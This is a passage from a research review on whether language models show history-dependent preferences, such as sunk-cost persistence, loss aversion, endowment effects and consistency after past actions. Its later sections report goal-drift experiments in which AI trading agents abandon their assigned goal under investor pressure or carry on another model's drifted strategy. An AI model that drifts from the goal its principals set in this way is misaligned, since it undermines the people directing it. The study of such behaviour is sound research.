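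Models can behave differently when they have to act over many steps. In a task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models try to fill as many nets as possible, and can abandon their current goal for a better one. The researchers calculated how much an agent would gain by abandoning its goal at each point, then estimated the gain at which it was equally likely to persist or switch. This threshold would be zero for an agent that maximized its results. A higher threshold means the agent persists too long.

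People persisted too long, as in earlier research. Qwen3 32B had a similar bias, and GPT-5 had a stronger one. When GPT-5 switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did, but it filled fewer nets on average because it persisted longer.

GPT-5 could evidently compare the alternatives once it had decided to switch, so it didn't persist simply because it couldn't find the best one. But the task doesn't compare agents that made the same progress in different ways, so GPT-5 may have persisted for some reason other than a preference for honoring its own past effort. It may have overestimated the value of its current goal, or it may have wanted to finish whatever was under way, including work that someone else had started.

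### Ten steps toward a dead end

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched-state test of persistence in language-model agents. The full study used 1,000 small worlds of invented people, organizations and events, each made up of 19 to 29 short documents. An agent could search the documents by keyword or open one. Because every fact was invented, the models couldn't answer from memory.

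One question in the sunk cost experiment was which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Four documents together showed that the curator came from an observatory's delegation, that Dagny Hollman led that delegation and was the curator, that she left to start an organization in Harrowgate, and that its name was Cobalt Laboratories. Other documents led from the event's organizing committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, which was unrelated to the answer.

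Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its context with a record of up to ten searches along the wrong route, written as if the agent had made them itself. The record showed the results that the search tool would have returned for those searches. The agent then had 12 new searches or document readings to use, however long the record was. Xiao and Yu counted it as having switched strategy if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the correct route.

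To control for length, Xiao and Yu also wrote a neutral history with the same number of searches and almost the same length, but containing only irrelevant documents from the same world. Let $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ be the rates of switching after no history, the neutral history and ten dead-end steps. Then

$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D)$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of having any history of that length, and the second is the effect of the dead-end content. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead-end history. Length therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead-end content accounts for the other 63.5.

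The other eight models always switched, both with no history and with the neutral history. The table shows how often each model switched after the two kinds of history, based on 194 to 200 worlds per model. The last column comes from a separate comparison described below.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead ends | Drop due to dead-end content (points) | Extra switching if the work was another assistant's (points) |
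|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | −0.5 |

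Dead-end content significantly reduced switching in eight of the nine models. The exception was MiniMax M2.5. The effect was large only for Qwen3-Next, while the other seven models still switched in more than 80% of worlds. (A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, couldn't take part because its safety filter blocked the invented search histories.)

Xiao and Yu then tested whether it mattered who had done the work. They summarized the same dead-end searches in a short list and introduced it either as the model's own work or as a previous assistant's notes. An agent attached to its own past effort should switch more readily when the work was someone else's. No model showed a statistically significant difference, and Qwen3-Next's estimate went the other way, with 8 points less switching after another assistant's work.

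This is inconclusive evidence against attachment to one's own work. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol switched equally often under both descriptions. Ownership may not have mattered to them, or the short list may have had so little effect that they always switched, whoever had made the searches. A better test would keep the full search record, which did reduce switching, and change only who made the searches.

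### How the order of search results affects what an agent learns

Xiao and Yu also changed the order of the first page of search results. The page contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The agent could search or read only three times in total. Listing the wrong document before the right one made nine of the ten models significantly more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. Too many of Fable 5's responses were missing to tell which way the effect went.

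When the researchers instead put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, the order had no detectable effect on nine models and a 7.5-point effect on Qwen3-Next. The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because agents in the search condition saw only short extracts until they opened a document. But the contrast suggests that the order of results matters more when an agent has to decide what to read.

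The order of the results may have influenced what Opus 5 read, and so what it believed when it answered. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 worlds and never gave the wrong answer in those. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5, by contrast, opened the right document in 181 worlds and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them, so failing to open that document can't explain most of its mistakes.

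In a third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The suggested name appeared in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% without the suggestion, and the model found evidence for the right answer much less often. When the models had to state their own guess before searching, no model's accuracy fell detectably. This fits the finding that ownership made no difference to switching, although a model's own guess about invented people may be too vague to commit it to anything.

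### Why the vignettes and the search task may disagree

The results may differ partly because the studies tested different models. Barkett and colleagues tested only o4-mini and Bose tested only gpt-oss-120B for sunk costs, and the search experiment included neither model. If tested on the business vignettes, Qwen3-Next might escalate there too.

The tasks are also very different. In a vignette, the model reads how the project is doing and chooses between listed options, while the search agent has to realize that its route is failing and think of another one. Vignettes about failing projects also resemble famous psychology experiments, so a model may have learned the approved answer from its training data. It is less likely to recognize a list of searches about the Norwick Trials as a test of sunk costs.

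A vignette describes the past in a sentence or two, whereas the search record contains ten complete searches and their results, including names and phrases that the agent can reuse in its next search.

### Past effort or a misleading trail?

Dead ends affect models' choices in the search experiment, so those choices are history-dependent, but this isn't yet evidence that models prefer to honor past effort. The dead-end record and the neutral one contain different information, as well as different amounts of relevant work. In the Norwick Trials example, the question asks for an organization, and the dead-end route leads to one. A model could mistake that organization, Meridian Analytics, for the answer, or think that it was getting close. It would then continue because of a mistaken belief rather than a preference for honoring past effort.

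An agent that believed it had found the answer might also stop searching, which would count as not switching even though it hadn't persisted with anything. Another experiment by Xiao and Yu suggests that this could matter. They arranged for the agent's first five searches to favor the wrong route, rather than writing a false history. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 worlds, and it switched in 24 of them. Its overall switching rate was just 12%, mostly because it had stopped searching. These 25 cases may be unusual, but they show that an agent can have a low switching rate without continuing to search the wrong route.

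The record could also affect processing by making certain words more prominent. After ten searches about the organizing committee and its members, those names are an obvious choice for the eleventh. Language-model agents sometimes repeat actions that have clearly failed, and this needn't involve any concern for past effort. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so in 13 of the 47 failed runs that *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined. Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already fallen sharply after two dead-end steps, and a strong response to the names in the record seems a more likely explanation than a strong attachment to so little work.

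The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. After the dead-end record, the user told the agent to "continue your investigation from where you left off", which a cooperative model could take as a request to stay on the same route. After a neutral history, the same words would not suggest any particular route.

A tester could address the information problem by adding a sentence to both histories saying that the organizing committee has no connection to the answer. If the model relied on that sentence and the dead-end record still reduced switching, a mistaken belief about the route would be a less likely explanation. But the names in the record could still prompt the agent to return to that route.

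To separate the effect of spending from these other influences, the tester could adapt the theater experiment. Every agent would receive a record of the same ten searches with the same results, and have the same budget left. The records would differ only in the price of each search, which would be \$1 in one version and \$1,000 in the other. The tester should state in the prompt that the prices were set at random, since a high price might otherwise suggest that the searches were valuable. An agent that is following a trail of familiar names should switch equally often in both versions, while one that persists to avoid wasting what it has spent should switch less often after the expensive searches.

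## Ownership, gains and losses

People show the endowment effect when the lowest price they would accept for a good they own is higher than the highest price they would pay to buy it. The usual explanation is reference dependence, which means judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what a person has now. For someone who owns a mug, the reference point includes the mug, so selling it counts as a loss.

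Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, gives a change of $x$ from the reference point the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent $\sigma$ sets how quickly sensitivity fades as amounts grow, and $\lambda$ is the weight of losses relative to gains. An agent with $\lambda$ above 1 is loss-averse. The full theory also distorts probabilities, but the examples below leave probabilities unchanged and set $\sigma$ to 1.

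Consider a coin toss that wins \$15 or loses \$10. With $\lambda = 1$, its value is

$$0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 10 = 2.5$$

and with $\lambda = 2.25$, the classic estimate for people, it is

$$0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 2.25 \times 10 = -3.75$$

The first agent accepts the toss and the second refuses it. The second would want a prize of more than \$22.50 before risking \$10.

### When a price gap depends on history

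Loss aversion produces an endowment effect. The table shows the price at which an agent is indifferent between money and a mug that it values at \$4. The "chooser" owns no mug and can take either one for free.

| Agent | What it would lose | Price if $\lambda = 1$ | Price if $\lambda = 2.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The mug | \$4 | \$9.00 |
| Chooser | Nothing | \$4 | \$4.00 |
| Buyer | The money | \$4 | \$1.78 |

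A gap between the seller's price and the buyer's doesn't prove that preferences depend on history. If both start with \$20, the seller can end up with the mug and \$20, but the buyer can't get the mug without spending something. Ownership changes which outcomes they can reach, so it belongs in the state. An agent that ranks only final holdings can therefore have different buying and selling prices. For example, it might need \$20 for the train home and value a mug at \$6 once it has the fare. It won't pay anything for a mug if it has only \$20, but it will sell one for \$6 if it starts with both the mug and \$20.

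The seller and the chooser are a better comparison. If both have \$20 and the price is \$5, each ends up with either the mug and \$20 or no mug and \$25. Only their starting points differ, as in a path-reversal test. If the seller keeps the mug and the chooser takes the money, their choices depend on history.

Loss aversion in gambles needs the same check. An agent with \$100 that refuses the coin toss above is choosing a certain \$100 over an even chance of \$115 or \$90, perhaps because it owes someone \$100 tomorrow. The tester can start the agent with \$90 instead and offer the same final amounts, as a choice between a certain \$10 and an even chance of \$25 or nothing. A loss-averse agent with $\lambda = 2.25$ now values the toss at 12.5 and the certain gain at 10, so it takes the toss it refused when it had \$100. An agent that refused because of its debt would refuse both times.

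### Models that sell for less than they would pay

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* that GPT-3.5, like people, valued an item it owned more than an identical item it had just found. They suggested that patterns in language might help produce such effects, since the model has no feelings about losing things. A more recent experiment found the opposite pattern in selling and buying prices.

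*Sparks of Rationality* asked small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families to price everyday goods, including a plain white mug and a travel umbrella. One prompt told the model that it had just received the item and asked for the lowest price it would accept. The other told the model that it didn't own the item and asked for the most it would pay. Under neutral prompts, every model's average selling price was below its average buying price. Qwen3-4B, for example, averaged \$5.17 for selling and \$7.89 for buying.

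To test whether the models took selling as a sign of wanting to get rid of something, the researchers told Qwen3-4B that it had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it. Its average selling price fell to \$3.84. When they described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy, the price was \$4.13, still far below the buying price. They suggest that training to be helpful leads models to name a fair price instead of holding out for a high one. The words "minimum" and "maximum", which the prompts printed in capitals, may also have widened the gap between the selling and buying prices. Asking the model to say yes or no to each of a series of fixed prices would remove that difference in wording.

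If Qwen3-4B traded at these prices, it would fail a costly-cycle test, because a trader could sell it an average item for \$7.89, buy it back for \$5.17 and repeat, gaining \$2.72 each time. But the model only named prices, in separate prompts, and never had to trade at them. The experiment also had no choosers and didn't specify how much money the seller and buyer had. It is good evidence against a human-like endowment effect in these models' stated prices, but it can't show whether ownership would change their choices between the same final holdings.

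### Loss aversion in choices and in reported feelings

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) estimated $\lambda$ for nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model simulated 30 participants, who each made 90 choices between a guaranteed amount and an even gamble, with wins and losses of up to £12. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the classic study of people and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. The model with the highest estimate would only narrowly refuse the toss for \$15 or −\$10, if it treated the amounts and odds as in the example above.

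Five of the nine models mostly followed expected value, taking the gamble in at least 94% of choices where it paid more on average and in at most 10% where it paid less. When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the certain amount. This is ordinary risk aversion, which a ranking of final amounts can explain.

The alternative to every gamble that could bring either a win or a loss was a certain £0, and the experiment never offered the same final amounts from a different starting point. A loss-aversion estimate well above 1 would therefore not have established history-dependence. However, the low estimates make a strong dislike of losses unlikely in these choices.

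The same models gave a different impression when they rated how wins and losses would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. Each outcome had its own prompt, and eight of the nine models rated wins as more intense than equal losses overall. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway from zero to the bottom. Marks and Vollberg stress that these ratings aren't evidence that models feel anything.

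GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 could also rate the same win differently depending on the ratings that came before it. In isolation, both models rated even small wins as very good, so larger wins could hardly score higher. When the prompt included the model's earlier ratings, the scores rose more evenly with the amount, and when the model rated all the outcomes together, they became almost proportional to it. The models were probably adjusting how they used the scale, which is an effect on processing. Their ratings also didn't reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did, so a tester shouldn't take a rating as a measure of preference.

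### Does prospect theory fit?

Two papers from August 2025 reach different conclusions about whether prospect theory describes language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted the theory's parameters to choices between lotteries with stated odds. They counted a fit as reliable if its predicted choice rates were off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and it beat random guessing by a set margin.

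| Model | Estimated $\lambda$ | Average error (points) | Reliable fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 33 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 16 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 5 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 26 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 16 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | 12 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 13 | Yes |

Taken literally, Qwen2.5-7B's $\lambda$ of 0.01 means the model gives almost no weight to a loss of \$100, so a reliable fit in this sense doesn't guarantee a believable preference. GPT-5 Mini's 4.00 is also doubtful. Reasoning models often choose by calculating expected values, but the prompts for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash told them not to. Marks and Vollberg's experiment found a $\lambda$ barely above 1 for GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5 Mini.

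Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested a different prediction. If $\sigma$ is below 1, prospect theory implies that an agent avoids risk when it stands to gain and seeks it when it stands to lose. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same expected value, and had a "gain" and a "loss" version. Payne tested five model versions, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

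The predicted effect was very large in a scenario about a championship match with two minutes left. When the score was tied, 89% of answers favored the safe strategy and under 1% the riskiest. When the team was 15 points behind, 86% favored the riskiest. But a coach who cares only about winning could make the same choices without any reference dependence. In a tied match, a certain half-point lead could win the title, whereas the riskiest strategy has only a 25% chance of producing any lead. A team 15 points behind will lose if it plays safe, so it has little to lose by gambling.

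The other scenarios were less favorable to the theory. The gain and loss versions of a business merger scenario produced nearly the same choices. In a career-change scenario, the models were more cautious in the loss version, with 87% choosing the safest option compared with 42% in the gain version. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematical form of the choices, the framing effect disappeared.

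The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues found no consistent loss aversion in choices between numerical lotteries, and Payne found effects that appeared or disappeared depending on the story. Neither paper tested whether models choose differently when the starting point changes but the final outcomes stay the same.

### The same two jobs from opposite starting points

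Status quo bias is the tendency to favor an option because it is already in place. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, came closest to testing for it with reversed starting points. In one scenario, an assistant professor at College A, a prestigious east coast college, could stay or move to College B, a less prestigious west coast college where tenure was more likely. In another version, the professor was at B and could move to A. The researchers gave three scenarios of this kind to 1,100 people, then to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and smaller versions of both. Each simulated participant was based on one of the people.

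The two versions don't have the same final outcomes, because someone who moves across the country has to leave their home and colleagues. Even an agent with state-based preferences could reasonably stay at either college. The prompts also listed staying as the first option in both versions, so a position effect could look like status quo bias.

More seriously, at least one reported effect size does not match the data. Pilli and Nallur use Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. In their table for an investment scenario, 74% of people chose the moderate-risk company when they had inherited shares in it, and 22% chose it when they had inherited shares in the high-risk one. Those rates imply a large status quo effect of about 1.1, but the reported effect is 0.09.

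The reported figure instead matches the difference between the rates at which people stayed with the moderate-risk company (74%) and the high-risk one (78%). The same is true of the other two scenarios. On that measure, someone who always stayed put would score 0, and someone who always chose College A, wherever they started, would score 3.14. Either the choice rates or the effect sizes must be wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 2.78 in the college scenario, which could mean it nearly always stayed or nearly always chose the same college. The result needs checking against the original data.

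The experiment does show that instructions can change the result. In the investment scenario, GPT-4.1 scored 0.15 when told only that it was a participant in a study, 0.01 when told to answer naturally as a human participant, and 2.77 when told to be highly susceptible to biases, including status quo bias. Its choices must have changed, however one reads the measure. When a model acts biased because it was told to, its choices don't show what it would prefer without that instruction.

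### Copying descriptions of human bias

Models may also imitate people without being told to. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B with two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt reported that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These preferences are not evidence that people like Tenits themselves, because the Tenits were worth more in each pair. The models still favored Tenits in their own choices, and GPT-4o always inferred in its explanations that people preferred them.

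When the prompt instead stated that people accept fewer Tenits in place of more Tanas, which does reveal a preference, the models copied that too. About 38% of simulated participants followed the reported preference when doing so did not lower their expected payoff, but only 17% did when it halved that payoff.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested loss aversion. The models could accept or reject coin tosses that would either win \$6 or lose an amount that varied between tosses. If a model accepted a possible loss of \$4 but not \$5, its $\lambda$ was the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. Before choosing, the models read either the results of an invented experiment on people or the abstract of a real meta-analysis.

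| What the prompt described | GPT-4o's $\lambda$ | Qwen2.5-72B's $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment, loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Invented experiment, people who favor gains | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Real abstract, strong loss aversion | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Real abstract, no significant loss aversion | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The figures for the invented experiments come from prompts that described a sample of 10,583 people. Changing the sample size to 43 made almost no difference, though a sample that small is much weaker evidence about people in general. When GPT-4o was given no research to read, it had a $\lambda$ of 1.09.

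The abstracts are weaker evidence of imitation than the invented experiments, because the prompts with abstracts told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model could reasonably take this as a request to choose as the people in the research did.

These experiments changed the prompt, not the training data, so they don't show that training on text about biases makes models biased. Training text probably does influence how models describe gains and losses. Marks and Vollberg found that a version of Llama-3.1-405B trained only to predict text already rated wins more intensely than equal losses. But if models simply imitated the research literature, they would show a $\lambda$ near 2 and set selling prices above buying prices. Most models do neither unless the prompt describes human bias.

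### Can an imitated bias be a preference?

A model that learned loss aversion from human writing could still be loss-averse, just as people have real tastes that they picked up from others. The preference is real if the model would keep choosing that way when the prompt no longer suggests it and when doing so means giving something up.

The currency experiments suggest three other reasons for copying. The model may treat other people's choices as evidence that an option is better, it may believe that the user wants a typical human answer, or the description may make certain words more likely. The first two are beliefs, and the third is an effect on processing. Copying became less common when it cost more, which fits a weak preference but also an agent that weighs doubtful evidence against a certain loss.

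A tester could combine the seller and chooser from the mug example with the prompts about research. Both agents would choose between the same final holdings after reading a paper that reports a strong endowment effect, a paper that reports none, or an unrelated paper of the same length. The tester would ask for the model's own choice, not a prediction of what people would do. If sellers demand more money than choosers only after reading about the endowment effect, the model is responding to the paper. If the gap is the same after all three papers, and sellers still turn down money that choosers accept as the offer rises by a dollar or two, a history-dependent preference becomes a much better explanation, even if the model learned it from people.

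## Earlier actions in a language model's context

A language model writes by predicting how a text continues. When it works as an agent, that text includes a record of its earlier actions. Suppose a model manages a portfolio, and its context shows it buying oil stocks ten quarters in a row. It may buy them again in the eleventh for several reasons. The earlier purchases could be evidence that the client wants oil stocks. The model could be continuing a pattern, as it would with any repetitive text. Or it could be committed to oil stocks, ranking their purchase higher because it has bought them before.

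Earlier actions could influence a model as evidence, which changes its beliefs, as a pattern, which affects its processing, or as a commitment. Only a commitment would be a history-dependent preference. If the actions serve as evidence, they should stop influencing the model once the prompt settles the question they bear on. If they serve as a pattern, they should influence the model no matter who took them, even if they failed or made no sense. If they serve as a commitment, their influence should depend on whether the model itself took them, and perhaps on whether it had a choice.

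### Writing an essay, then giving an opinion

Psychologists study commitment by getting people to write essays arguing for something they don't believe. People often shift their opinion toward what they wrote, mainly when they feel they wrote it voluntarily. Someone whose boss ordered them to write the essay can attribute it to the order and keep their old opinion.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it to give its "true perceptions" rather than base its answers on the essay, and asked it four questions about Putin's leadership and record, each on a seven-point scale.

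The second study had 900 trials, 150 for each combination of essay and instruction. In half of the trials, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they invited it to choose freely between a positive and a negative essay, but added that they already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful. The table shows the average rating of Putin in standard deviations.

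| Essay | Ordered to write it | Invited to choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it had one. About three-quarters of the effect appeared without any choice, whereas people usually change their minds little after following an order. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of this could be a "context window effect", in which positive text makes more positive text likely. But they argue that this can't explain why the gap was larger when GPT-4o was invited to choose. They take the increase as a sign of something like the human drive for consistency.

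They also checked whether GPT-4o had simply written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. Claude 3.5 rated the essays' quality and how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings barely reduced the effect of choice.

But the two instructions differ in more than whether they offered a choice. The invitation also said which essay the researchers needed, and this was still in the context when GPT-4o gave its ratings, so it may have inferred which opinion the researchers wanted to hear. GPT-4o was presumably also trained on many descriptions of such experiments, and it may have continued the text the way those descriptions usually end, much as models copied reported loss aversion in the currency experiments.

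A tester could check the first possibility by adding the same explanation to the order. Using one fixed essay after both instructions would remove any remaining differences between the essays. The tester could also attribute that essay to another writer in half of the trials. If GPT-4o's opinion shifted just as much in those trials, its own authorship would not explain the shift.

### Good and bad deeds

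La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, varied who had acted. They gave eight open-weight models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the role of a named person such as Alex. The prompt described a morally good, bad or neutral thing that person did last week, and then an unrelated decision. In one example, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. La Cava and Tagarelli read the probability of each answer directly from the model and rotated the answer labels to cancel any preference for a particular letter.

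The models were more likely to choose the most moral option after a good deed than after a bad one. The difference ranged from 0.1 percentage points for OLMo 2 1B to 15.4 for Gemma 2 9B, and was statistically significant in five of the eight models. Good deeds generally had a larger effect than bad ones. No model became less moral on average after a good deed, whereas people sometimes treat one as permission to be selfish.

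In four models, the good deed had less effect on Alex's choice when another person had done it. The other person's deed still shifted the choice detectably in three models. For Gemma 2 9B, a good deed raised the log-odds of the most moral option by 1.04 if Alex had done it and by 0.59 if someone else had. More than half of the effect therefore didn't depend on who did it. A pleasant event with no moral significance also raised the log-odds, by 0.41, so part of the effect may come from positive text in general.

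The rest probably comes from what Alex's earlier conduct suggests about Alex, rather than from a commitment to that conduct. Someone who helped a neighbor last week is more likely than average to return €30, and a novelist who knew nothing else about the character would write the scene accordingly. The model itself did none of these deeds. A test for commitment would need the model to make the first moral choice itself and then choose again, without portraying anyone else.

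La Cava and Tagarelli also examined whether the models' internal activity reflected the deeds. They took the average difference between each model's activity after good deeds and after neutral ones as a "direction". In OLMo 2 7B, activity along this direction was higher after the good deed than after the neutral one in 75% of new pairs. Yet a good deed raised the probability of the most moral option by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. A model can evidently keep information about past conduct without using it much.

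In Gemma 2 2B, a good deed in the prompt raised the probability of the most moral option by 3.2 percentage points, while artificially adding the direction to a prompt with a neutral deed raised it by 17.1. This shows that the activity can influence the choice, but not whether it represents a belief about Alex's character or a preference for acting consistently.

### Goals that change during a task

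Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal as a task goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. In the system prompt, the instructions placed before everything else, they told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. As the model traded over many simulated quarters, they put it under pressure with emails from unhappy investors, news of rivals' success and distracting technical questions. If the model strayed from its goal, it also received favorable news about its new strategy. None of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal.

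The drift score is the share of money that an agent invests according to its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only goal removed most of the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to unclear instructions, because an investor's email is evidence about what the firm wants.

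Clear instructions helped less once a model had a record of pursuing something else. In another version, the models had to seek profits first to grow the fund, then return to cutting emissions once it reached a certain size. All four models drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs. The models were generally worse at selling the profitable stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

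Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for this drift. If the models drifted because their instructions were far back in the context, meaningless filler of the same length should have had the same effect. It mostly caused much less drift. To test whether the models were copying a pattern, the researchers kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced all the agent's actions with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original task tended to be the most affected.

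The researchers call this only suggestive evidence because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also invests in nothing, which the score counts as complete drift even though the agent isn't pursuing profits. The test shows that models can copy useless behavior from their context, but it is less clear that copying caused them to pursue the wrong goal.

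The third explanation was that some models drift less because they write reminders of their original goal while pursuing the temporary one. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continue from the other's record of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's record than after its own, and Sonnet's new investments strayed from its goal for the first time after GPT-4o mini's record. However, most of these differences were not statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini still drifted much more than Sonnet when both continued from the same record.

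### Taking over from a model that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. With profit as the goal and an explicit system prompt, GPT-4o-mini still drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, but the newer models barely drifted. The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and made each of the other models continue it for ten more quarters.

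Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the direction GPT-4o-mini had taken. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o-mini had first spent 32 quarters on the opposite goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

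The models that drifted were continuing another model's behavior, so this experiment provides little evidence that models are committed to their own past actions. However, a model may not detect that another model produced the record, because it appears in the context as the agent's own turns. The earlier actions also provided evidence about the task, which explains some of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal. Without that sentence, it could reasonably have inferred from the portfolio that it should keep the existing stocks. For most of the other models, the sentence made little or no difference.

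A model that takes over GPT-4o-mini's run inherits its portfolio as well as its record, so the state also changes, and the model has to sell stocks that it would never have bought. In the harder version, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. A tester could measure how much the record matters by giving a model the same portfolio and market data without the earlier trades. If the model still kept the wrong stocks, the record would not be the reason.

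A tendency to obey the most recent message doesn't fully explain drift either. When a user directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt better than every model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to continue GPT-4o-mini's drift. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room, and they conclude that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the environment.

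The researchers expected a model's own record to influence it more strongly, because some research suggests that models can recognize and favor their own writing. To test this, they had each model pursue profits for 15 quarters. They then rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change, and let the model continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

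The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are the clearest evidence against models having a special attachment to their own earlier actions. The standard version of the model continued GPT-4o-mini's drift but abandoned its own earlier goal as soon as the system prompt changed. The two tests also differ in their goals and length, so this comparison is rough. A more direct test would give a model the same record each time and vary only whether the prompt attributes it to that model or to another.

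### Repeating an action that failed

An agent should be least committed to past actions that failed, so repeated failures are a good place to look for copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one set of tasks, the models called software tools, for example by writing a command to look up a booking. In the other, they repaired faulty programs. When an agent's command fails, most agent software adds the command and the error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them.

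In every model, a failed attempt at a command made the same command more likely. Among four possible commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the attempt.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the command had worked. This splits the change in the command's log-probability into two parts:

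$$\ln\frac{P(a \mid \text{failed})}{P(a \mid \text{none})} = \ln\frac{P(a \mid \text{neutral})}{P(a \mid \text{none})} + \ln\frac{P(a \mid \text{failed})}{P(a \mid \text{neutral})}$$

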